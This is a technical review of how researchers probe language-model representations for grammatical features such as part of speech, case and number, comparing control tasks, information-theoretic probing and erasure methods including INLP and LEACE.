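The simplest probe is linear. It scores each label by computing *Ah* + *b*, where *h* is the word's vector and *A* and *b* hold trainable weights, and picks the label with the highest score. The main alternative is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which puts one or more layers of nonlinear units between the vector and the labels. With 1,024 numbers per vector and 45 labels, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million. With that many weights, the MLP can learn a lot that has little to do with how the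 model represents grammar.

A high probe score can mislead in three ways. The probe may have memorised which words take which label, detected another property that correlates with the label, or found information that the model never uses.

### Memorised words

The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates memorisation with an invented language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A model represents each word as either M or N, so it can't separate all three. But if the representation also identifies the word, as real vectors usually do, a probe can learn from its training labels which words are R and which are S. It can then label words accurately even though the model doesn't distinguish R from S.

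In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. Their control task gives every English word a random part-of-speech tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. No model could have learned these tags in advance, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

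| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Cutting the MLP to ten hidden units removed much of its capacity to memorise while barely reducing its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by randomly switching off units during training, didn't help. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags, so using a linear probe doesn't rule out memorisation. But a high control score shows only what a probe can memorise, not that it relied on memorisation for the real tags.

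The MLP probe often labelled a singular proper noun ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP was detecting the "-s" and the proper noun separately and combining them, which would be a shortcut in the probe.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% on ELMo's first layer to 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may give higher accuracy only because it makes words easier to identify.

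Control tasks can miss shortcuts in probes for grammatical features. A nominative detector that flags every pronoun could have high selectivity because it relies on word class, which the representation contains, rather than on memorised arbitrary pairs of words and labels. A probe that memorises a large vocabulary badly could also still learn the ten or so Spanish nominative forms.

### The dispute over control tasks

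Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label *T* and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains once the representation *R* is known. A probe's expected loss, measured as the number of bits needed to encode the labels with its predictions, can't be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*). Subtracting that loss from *H*(*T*) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this account there is no difference between learning the task and finding the structure.

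They also object to the control tasks themselves. Giving each word one fixed label removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb, and makes a lookup table the best possible solution. Selectivity also penalises memorisation, although people memorise much of what they know about their language.

Pimentel and colleagues point out a problem with their position. If a model gives every sentence a distinct set of vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then measure a property of the language and provide no information about the model. They conclude that researchers need a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

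In their experiments, multilingual BERT provided more information about part of speech than fastText in only five of eleven languages. FastText gives each word one fixed vector. The gain was 8.8% in Korean and 4.4% in English, but Turkish showed a 4.2% loss. A loss is impossible in theory, so it must come from the probe's failure to learn from limited data. For dependency labels, such as "subject" and "object", BERT did better in every language, by at most about 12%. Part of speech is evidently a poor test of what a model learns from context, because the word alone is usually enough to identify it.

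*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. This narrows the technical disagreement, but researchers still disagree about the purpose of probing. Pimentel and colleagues are right that a control task measures the probe's capacity more than the contents of the representation. But mutual information can't show whether a representation makes case easier to read than the raw text does, which is often what the researcher wants to know.

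### Measuring what word class leaves unexplained

In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues reject mutual information as the goal of probing. An encrypted document carries as much mutual information about its topic as the decrypted version, but someone without the key can use only the decrypted one. They instead use V-information, a measure from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) that counts only the information a chosen family of functions can extract.

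If V is that family, for example all linear probes, the uncertainty about a label *Y* given a representation *R* is

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*(*y* | *r*) that any *f* in V can achieve,

where *f*(*y* | *r*) is the probability that probe *f* gives to the correct label. V-information is the reduction in uncertainty, *I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*). If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

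Conditional probing measures what the representation adds to a known cue *B*:

*I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *R*).

To estimate this, a researcher trains one probe on *B* joined to *R* and another on *B* joined to a string of zeros, then subtracts one score from the other. The older method compared a probe on *R* alone with a probe on *B* alone, which lowered *R*'s score for lacking information that *B* already supplied.

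Hewitt and colleagues used each word's context-free vector as *B*. The older method gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the baseline for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between layers was a loss of word identity. In RoBERTa, too, part-of-speech information from context lasted into deeper layers than the older method indicated.

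The same method can isolate a grammatical feature if *B* is the word class. In the invented text from earlier, 300 of 10,000 words are nominative, and all 300 are among the 500 pronouns. The uncertainty about whether a word is nominative is 0.194 bits per word. Once the word class is known, only the pronouns are uncertain. They make up 5% of the words, with 0.971 bits of uncertainty each, so the average over all words falls to 0.049 bits.

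| What the probe can read from the representation | Information about nominative case | Information beyond word class |
|---|---|---|
| Word class only | 0.146 bits | 0 |
| Case, perfectly | 0.194 bits | 0.049 bits |

Word class alone provides three quarters of the information, so a pronoun detector scores fairly well in the middle column but zero in the last.

For a linear probe, this amounts to comparing pronouns only with other pronouns. The probe can use *B* to rule out every noun and verb, so its weights on *R* only have to separate nominative pronouns from other pronouns. For a feature found on several word classes, such as number, the same weights would have to work for all of them. Adding the word's own vector to *B* would also remove credit for memorised forms.

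### Neighbouring words and familiar meanings

Conditioning requires the researcher to specify the cue, and some cues are easy to overlook. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained a small probe to identify a word's neighbours from that word's vector alone. With vectors from BERT's best layers, the probe identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time, out of 8,282 possible words. Accuracy was 24.2% for words two steps away and 14.7% for words three steps away. At the layer before BERT adds context, accuracy was between about 6% and 12% for all these positions.

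These results undermine many researchers' assumption that a probe given one word's vector couldn't work out grammar from the surrounding words. A probe for case could label "you" as a subject because a verb comes next, even if the model doesn't represent subjects. Under what Kunz and Kuhlmann call the context-only hypothesis, the probe uses only the identity of nearby words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to rule this hypothesis out.

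Control tasks can't rule out this shortcut, because their random labels have no connection with context. Comparing the trained model with an untrained network isn't enough either, since the trained model may simply store the neighbouring words better. Restricting the probe's training data also fails to rule out the shortcut. When trained on only a few hundred examples, probes for dependency relations did better on BERT's context-free layer than on its sixth layer, probably because simple cues such as the word "the" were easier to learn there.

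Kunz and Kuhlmann show that the information is available, but not that ordinary probes rely on it. Conflict examples would help to settle whether they do. In "the dog that chased you saw the cat", "you" is an object even though a verb follows it, so a probe that used the next word as its cue would mislabel "you" as a subject.

Meaning can also help a probe guess grammar. In a sentence about a dog, a bone and eating, the dog is the likely subject even if the word order is unknown. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell removed much of this help by replacing words in English test sentences with invented ones that had matching grammatical forms, as in "I povicated your briticists very much". They called these "Jabberwocky" sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They trained probes on ordinary sentences, then tested how well the probes recovered each Jabberwocky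 sentence's dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on.

With one probe, the share of links recovered from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. BERT still beat a baseline of fixed word vectors and word positions by 20.4 points. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's other probe predicted how many links separate each pair of words, and they scored its predictions by their correlation with the true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignored the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking every word to the next one.

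The probes therefore got some of their accuracy from meaning. How much syntax the models represent is less clear. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that the drop in accuracy may reflect weak probes, and that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this. The models had also never seen the invented words, which could have made their representations worse.

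### Information the model does not need

A probe can detect a property accurately without showing that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this with MNLI, the collection of inference pairs. They trained networks only on pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense couldn't help these networks choose between the answers, because it never varied. They also made one training set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on ordinary MNLI samples of the same size. The table shows probe accuracy for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its word vectors. Guessing gives 50%.

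| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probe can't have reached these scores by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in its test data were absent from its training data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a related experiment on the full training set, starting the same network from random vectors lowered its probe accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, holding a property constant made almost no difference to its probe score.

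Ravichander and colleagues then made an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* did not affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller representations kept less of this irrelevant information.

The filtering of MNLI was imperfect, since the automatic rules for tense and number agreed with existing labels only 88 to 89% of the time, so some sentences with the other value probably got through. The networks were also older and smaller than BERT. Still, the near-identical scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs every property a probe can read from it. A network trained without any need for the property is a useful control. If a probe reads the property equally well from the control and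 the original model, its score is no evidence that the model uses it.

### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If syntax probes measured what models use, models with higher probe scores should tend to do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover dependency trees and compared the probes' scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. None of the three kinds of score significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy, and the best explained about 5% of the variation between models.

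Only one of the 13 grammatical topics in BLiMP, the agreement of words like "himself" with the nouns they refer to, showed a significant relationship. But a control probe, trained to predict how similar two words' fixed vectors are, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which should be unrelated. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat the positive result as probably spurious.

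They also looked at single links, such as the one between a verb and its subject. The probe succeeded if it found the relevant link, and the model succeeded if it chose the right sentence. For most models, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together only 40 to 60% of the time on three of four difficult test sets.

The models may still use syntax despite these results. A probe's score covers every link in a sentence, while a BLiMP pair may depend on just one. A modest relationship would also be easy to miss with 32 models, some of which have similar scores. The mismatch on single links is harder to explain in these ways. Either the models don't use the link in the form the probe reads, or they often have it and fail for some other reason.

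### Parts of speech in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few active components drawn from a large set. Researchers hope the components will be easier to interpret than the original vector. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for parts of speech among 131,072 components for Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. For each part of speech, they ranked the components by their weight in a linear probe. They then kept just enough of the top-ranked components that at least one was active on 95% of the words in that class. This left 498 components in all.

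| Input to the probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All components | Real | 0.88 |
| All components | Random for each word | 0.54 |
| Selected 498 components | Real | 0.87 |
| Half of the 498 replaced at random | Real | 0.69 |
| All of the 498 replaced at random | Real | 0.24 |
| Layer 30, without the autoencoder | Real | 0.92 |
| Word vectors before any context | Real | 0.88 |

Hewitt and Liang's random-label control gives a selectivity of 34 points. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays only a minor role. That is doubtful, because the model's context-free word vectors give the same accuracy as the autoencoder's components (last row). The control shows that the probe isn't merely memorising arbitrary pairs, but the probe could still rely on word identity, because a word's form usually reveals its part of speech. Conditioning on the word vectors would show how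 much the components add.

The random replacements show that the selection procedure found relevant components, but they are a fairly lenient comparison because a randomly chosen component is inactive on most words.

The groups were also not very specific. Their average distinctiveness score was 0.27, where 0.06 is chance and 1 would mean that a group was active only on its own part of speech. In simple test sentences, the groups were active on 94% of the words they should have matched, but only 19% of all their activations were on the right part of speech. Some of the compact groups may track particular words. Where the only determiner in the test sentences was "the", the determiner group responded identically every time. Bondielli and colleagues accept that a small group may reflect a small vocabulary rather than an abstract category, and that their method doesn't show whether the model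 uses these components.

### Different cues from the same data

A probe and a fine-tuned model can learn different cues from the same examples. One set of experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and 37 properties of text, including language, tone and truthfulness. In one training set, one class contained only Spanish code and the other only English prose. Testing a classifier on Spanish prose and English code then showed whether it had learned to detect language or code. In this case, the fine-tuned model had learned language.

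Across 1,326 such contests, the researcher could give each property a single number, its feature strength, so that

average log-odds in favour of property A over property B ≈ *s*_A − *s*_B.

A property's strength works like a chess rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. When strengths were fitted on all the other pairs, the stronger property won 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models. But the properties' strengths for probes and for fine-tuned models had a rank correlation of only 0.63.

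A little geometry explains the probe's choice. Let **a** be the average change in the model's vector when property A is present instead of absent, and **b** the same for B. In training the two properties always occur together, so the classes differ by **a** + **b**, and a simple linear probe scores vectors along that direction. A test passage with A but not B lies at ½(**a** − **b**) from the midpoint. Its score is

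½(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = ½(|**a**|² − |**b**|²).

The probe therefore follows whichever property moves the vector further, even if the researcher had the other in mind. The measured strengths fit this explanation well for probes that averaged the vectors over the whole passage, but less well for fine-tuning, which gave much more weight to some small cues, such as a single planted word.

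Naming the intended property in the prompt widened the difference, because fine-tuned models usually moved towards that property while the averaging probe hardly moved, even though the model had processed the instruction. The probe's position also mattered. In three other models, probes at the final position, where the model is about to answer, ranked the properties much as fine-tuning did, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for averaging probes.

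AI agents carried out most of this work, and the researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one of the many conclusions was wrong. The passages were also synthetic. If the main pattern holds, it matters most for properties that change the vectors very little. Lying was among the properties that changed them least at every layer, so a lie detector trained on lies that share a style may well detect the style rather than the lying.

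## Removing or changing a feature to test whether the model uses it

If a model reads a property from part of its representations, erasing that part should make the model worse at any task that requires the property. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) call the part that the model uses to make predictions a functional encoding. They call an encoding spurious if a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it.

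The test needs a task that requires the property and a model that does the task well. For grammatical number, subject-verb agreement is a good choice. A model that reliably picks "goes" over "go" after "The boy that holds the keys" must have some information about the number of "boy". If erasing an encoding of the property causes errors, the model probably used that encoding, provided the erasure removed all of the property and nothing else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls these two conditions completeness and selectivity, and reviews evidence that common methods fall short of both.

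### Projecting out a direction

Many of these experiments use iterative null-space projection (INLP), a four-step method that *Null It Out* (2020) introduced to remove protected attributes such as gender from representations.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. Its weights form a vector *θ*, the direction that the probe reads.
2. Multiply every word's vector *r* by the projector *P* = *I* − *θθ*ᵀ/‖*θ*‖², where *I* is the identity matrix and ‖*θ*‖ is the length of *θ*. This subtracts the part of *r* that lies along *θ*, so the probe now gives every word the same score.
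3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and project again. Stop when no new probe beats always guessing the most common label.
4. Apply all the projectors to the vectors inside the model and let the model finish its prediction.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions may each carry part of the property.

Suppose a model represents each word with two numbers. The first is 1 for nominative case, −1 for any other case and 0 for words without case. The second is 1 for pronouns and −1 for nouns, which are the only kinds of word. The linear probe that separates "he" from the rest by the widest margin has *θ* = (2, 1), and it labels a word nominative if its score is above 1. The score for "he" is 3 and ‖*θ*‖² is 5, so projecting out *θ* changes the representation of "he" from (1, 1) to (1, 1) − 3/5 × (2, 1) = (−0.2, 0.4).

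| Word | Original vector | Probe score | After one projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | (1, 1) | 3 | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| "him" | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−0.6, 1.2) |
| Any noun | (0, −1) | −1 | (0.4, −0.8) |

The new vectors all lie on one line, with "he" between "him" and the nouns, so no linear probe can pick out "he" alone. A probe could still flag every pronoun. In the invented text from earlier, with 300 nominative pronouns and 200 others among 10,000 words, that probe would be right 98% of the time, against 97% for never answering "nominative". INLP would therefore run a second round, which turns every vector into (0, 0) and so removes the difference between pronouns and nouns as well as case.

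### Controls for collateral damage

Any large change to a model's vectors can harm its predictions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore compared removing directions with INLP to removing the same number of random directions. If the random removal does as much harm, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property INLP targeted.

"Amnesic Probing" applied this test to BERT's final layer. With the word itself visible in the input, BERT identified it 94.1% of the time. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Removing information about where phrases begin and end did not lower accuracy, although probes could predict those boundaries with 83 to 85% accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation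 with the effect of removal.

The effect also depended on the word class. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing part-of-speech tags cut its accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Some of its guesses changed from function words to content words, such as "rotate" in place of "and".

As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and fine-tuned its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels such as "subject". INLP had taken out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove the dependency labels.

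Later methods, such as mean projection, remove far less. Mean projection removes the directions along which the classes' average vectors differ, using one projection per class. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other information less.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for linear erasure. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, all the classes have the same average vector. The formula is

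*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average of all the vectors. *W* rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear maps (with a constant shift allowed) that equalise the class averages, this one changes the vectors least. In a test on BERT it removed 17 dimensions where INLP removed 360.

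Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran part of the original experiment with all three methods. The table shows BERT's accuracy after removing the property, then after removing random directions.

| Property | INLP, original | INLP, rerun | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 61.9 / 89.7 | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |
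| Fine part of speech | 12.3 / 56.5 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Dependency label | 7.1 / 12.3 | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |

In the rerun, INLP needed more projections and failed the random control for two of the three properties. The other two methods passed every time, but their effects were much smaller. The drop for coarse parts of speech was 32 points with INLP in the original experiment and only 4 with LEACE, so INLP had probably removed much other useful information.

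The effect can still be large when erasure covers every layer. *LEACE* reports that removing part-of-speech information from the input to each layer of Meta's LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Random erasure made no difference. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that uses only word frequencies.

### Separate number encodings for nouns and verbs

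Lasri and colleagues used INLP to find out how BERT represents grammatical number when predicting a verb form. They took sentences from Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia collection, masked the verb, and counted BERT as correct if it gave the right form a higher probability than the wrong one. At each layer, they trained linear probes on four sets of vectors, taken from nouns, unmasked verbs, masked verbs, and a mixture of nouns and verbs.

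The probes for nouns, visible verbs and the mixture recovered grammatical number almost perfectly at every layer, as measured by V-information. A masked verb has no number information at the embedding layer, because the mask is the same for every verb. The information builds up over roughly the first seven layers as BERT incorporates the rest of the sentence.

The noun and verb probes used different directions, which were roughly opposite in the first six layers and nearly at right angles in later ones. At the lowest layers, a probe trained on nouns systematically misclassified verbs. Lasri and colleagues suggest that the cause is ambiguous words such as "hit", which is both a singular noun and a plural verb. The ending "-s" may also contribute, because it marks the plural on nouns and the singular on verbs.

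They then erased number at one position and layer at a time. The table shows how many percentage points BERT's agreement accuracy lost.

| Layer | Noun projectors, at the subject | Masked-verb projectors, at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Random directions cost at most 6 points at the embedding layer and 1 point elsewhere, so BERT does use these encodings.

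Lasri and colleagues then swapped the projectors. Projectors trained on verbs, visible or masked, did not harm agreement when applied to the subject noun, and projectors trained on nouns did not harm it when applied at the verb. This suggests that BERT uses different directions for number in nouns and verbs, since either projector should otherwise have removed number in both places. General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation for the losses in the table, because the noun projectors removed between 17 and 70 directions per layer without harming agreement at the verb.

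The mixed probe's accuracy does not reveal this separation. The probe decoded number perfectly from nouns, verbs and even masked verbs, as one would expect if the model had one general number feature. But its projectors harmed agreement when applied at the subject and had little effect when applied at the verb.

Pooling can hide two encodings. Suppose, for example, that a vector has two entries, and the first shows whether a noun is singular or plural while the second shows whether a verb is singular or plural.

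| Word | Original vector | Score with *θ* = (1, 1) | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Plural noun | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Singular verb | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Plural verb | (0, −1) | −1 | (0.5, −0.5) |

The pooled probe gets every word right. After one projection, singular nouns have the same vector as plural verbs, and plural nouns have the same vector as singular verbs. If all four kinds of word are equally common, no new pooled probe can beat chance, so INLP stops. But a probe trained only on nouns could still read their grammatical number perfectly, and so could the model. The example doesn't explain why Lasri's mixed projectors did more harm at the subject than at the verb.

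The layer-by-layer results also show why an erasure with little or no effect is hard to interpret. Erasing number at the verb in layer 3 had almost no effect because later layers could still get it from the noun. Erasing it at the noun in layer 10 had no effect because BERT had already passed it on. Most of the number information seems to reach the verb through other words in the sentence. When Lasri and colleagues blocked the verb position from attending directly to the noun (attention is how a transformer moves information between words), accuracy fell by about 10 points. Blocking every word from attending to the noun lowered accuracy by up to 40 points.

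### Erasing case without erasing pronouns

Lasri and colleagues could compare nouns with verbs because English marks number on both, but it marks nominative case only on pronouns. Suppose a researcher erases information about nominative case and the model becomes worse at filling the gap in "The teacher thanked ...". The model may have needed case to choose "him" over "he". But the erasure may also have removed information about whether a word is a pronoun, so that the model no longer expects a pronoun there.

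Neither of the usual controls can separate these explanations. Removing random directions tests whether the amount of damage matters, but not which property the erasure removed. Giving back the correct labels doesn't help either, because the label "nominative" also identifies the word as a pronoun.

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that this can happen even under very favourable conditions. They assume that a representation stores the concept separately from the features needed for the main task, and that the concept's features are enough for a perfect probe. A probe trained to maximise the margin will still use the main-task features if these also separate the hardest examples. This happens in the two-number model of case, where the case number alone distinguishes "he" from everything else, with a gap of 1 between "he"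 and the nouns. Adding the pronoun number widens the gap to about 1.8, so the probe uses both numbers, and INLP then damages both.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use a concept. One was a RoBERTa model that detected contradictions without relying on negation words, so erasing negation should not have affected its accuracy. But when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure, its accuracy eventually fell to chance. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model used negation. Stopping INLP early could make a classifier rely on the concept more than it had before. The researchers also tested adversarial removal, which trains a model to defeat a probe, and found that it left much of the concept in place.

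LEACE trains no probe, but correlated features affect it too. In the invented text, nominative pronouns have an average vector of (1, 1), and all other words average about (−0.02, −0.96) because nearly all of them are nouns. The difference, about (1.02, 1.96), lies more along word class than case. LEACE removes this direction, which leaves one number per word. Up to a change of scale, that number is −0.42 for "he", −0.46 for nouns and 1.35 for "him", so "he" now looks like a noun but is still easy to tell from "him".

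He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show why. The covariance between a word's vector and a property has one part from differences within each class and another from differences between the classes. For a property found on only one class, their formula reduces to

covariance = *qc* + *q*(1 − *q*)*ρ*(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀).

Here *q* is the share of words that are pronouns, *c* is the covariance among pronouns alone, *ρ* is the share of pronouns that are nominative, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average vectors of pronouns and nouns. In the example, the first term is (0.024, 0), which lies entirely along the case direction. The second is about (0.006, 0.057), which lies almost entirely along the word-class direction. An erasure fitted to the whole text therefore mostly targets word class rather than case.

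He and colleagues also prove that when a property and a class are correlated, any erasure that removes the property's linear signal both overall and within each class also destroys the linear signal for the class. Their experiments used images instead of text. In one set of chest X-rays, 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung. After ordinary LEACE, an attempt to detect tubes across all the images did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which would normally suggest a successful erasure. But the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

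He and colleagues address this by erasing only the differences within each class, which also works for grammatical case. Among pronouns, "he" and "him" differ by (2, 0), so erasing that direction turns both into (0, 1) and leaves nouns at (0, −1). They assume that every combination of property and class occurs, but English annotation has no nominative nouns, so the researcher would leave nouns out when fitting the erasure.

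To test whether a model uses case, a researcher could fit the erasure to equal numbers of nominative and other pronouns and apply it only where a pronoun appears or is missing. A new probe should then no longer detect case among pronouns, but another should still tell pronouns from nouns. If the model uses the erased encoding, it should become worse at choosing between "he" and "him" but still predict some pronoun about as often as before. Erasing random directions is still a useful control, as is leaving out a pair such as "she" and "her" when fitting, to guard against memorised words.

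Even then, the meaning of an erased case value is unclear. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only for properties that can be absent, such as a symptom of a disease. It treats erasure as ill-defined for changes between two positive values, such as one gender and another. Pronoun case is also a choice between positive values, and erasing it produces a vector halfway between "he" and "him", which may never occur when the model processes ordinary text.

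### Changing the sentence

Researchers can avoid such halfway vectors by changing the property in the text. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) did this for gender and number in real Spanish sentences. Its program changes one noun, then uses the sentence's dependency tree to find and adjust the words that agree with it. "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The second *el* stays because it agrees with *código*. A Spanish speaker judged 73 of 100 sampled changes correct.

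These pairs revealed a shortcut in ordinary probes. Probes predicted a noun's gender from a vector for the whole sentence with over 90% accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 60% when the test set included the changed sentences. The probes had evidently relied on other words that tend to go with one gender. For example, the program can change "The woman gave birth to 6 babies" to be about a man, and "gave birth" then suggests the wrong gender. Adding changed sentences to the training data improved the probes, but a large gap remained.

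Amini and colleagues also measured how changing a word's gender or number changed its vector in multilingual BERT, then averaged these changes for each word class. For gender, the average changes had a cosine similarity of 0.86 between nouns and adjectives, but only 0.58 between nouns and determiners (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The figures for number were almost the same. This fits Lasri's finding that encodings can differ by word class, although here they overlap.

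Changing the text lets a person read both sentences and check what changed. It also shows that the property affects the representation, but not which part of the representation the model uses. Amini and colleagues partly addressed this by adding the average change in representation to a word's original vector, which brought RoBERTa's predictions much closer to its predictions for the changed sentence. For grammatical number, however, the average difference between unrelated singular and plural examples worked slightly better, so the result isn't strong evidence that their method had isolated the property.

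The method also requires a word that can take both values of the feature. *Puente* ("bridge") is always masculine, so a feminine version would have to be a different noun. Amini and colleagues therefore changed the gender only of nouns for living beings. Case in English is even harder to change because a pronoun's case depends on its role in the sentence. Turning "he" into "him" means either rearranging the sentence or making it ungrammatical.

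### Spillover between German articles

Another option is to change the model's weights. German has six singular forms of "the" for twelve combinations of gender and case, so most forms have several uses. *Der*, for example, is masculine nominative, feminine dative and feminine genitive. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold used this overlap to ask whether models choose articles by rule.

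Researchers hid German definite articles in Wikipedia sentences and calculated how a model's weights would have to change to make it prefer a different article, such as *die* instead of *der*. A small network compressed these changes into a single direction for each pair of gender-case combinations. They trained the network to leave the other combinations unchanged. Adding a small multiple of the direction to the weights then made the model more likely to predict the new article.

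If the model follows grammatical rules, such an update should affect only the trained combination or others related to it by gender or case, and should not spill over to *der* in unrelated combinations. One update for GermanBERT, a German version of BERT, was trained only on feminine nouns to replace genitive *der* with accusative *die*. The table shows how much it raised the average probability of *die*.

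| Where the model predicts a word | Rise in the probability of *die* (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Feminine genitive *der* (trained) | 1.85 |
| Feminine dative *der* | 1.40 |
| Masculine nominative *der* | 0.66 |
| Text without articles | 0.18 |

Masculine nominative shares neither gender nor case with the trained pair, so the third row shows spillover. The updates also changed many of the same weights. Drechsel and colleagues compared the 1,000 weights that each update affected most. Among updates that exchanged the same two articles, the largest overlap between any two averaged 75 to 90% across six models. The corresponding figure was 39% in a control group whose combinations used different articles.

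Many of the changes did follow gender or case, so spillover does not explain the whole pattern. The largest model, a 3.2-billion-parameter LLaMA, did not show one of the clearest examples of spillover. Most shifts were below one percentage point because Drechsel and colleagues kept the updates small enough to preserve the models' general language ability.

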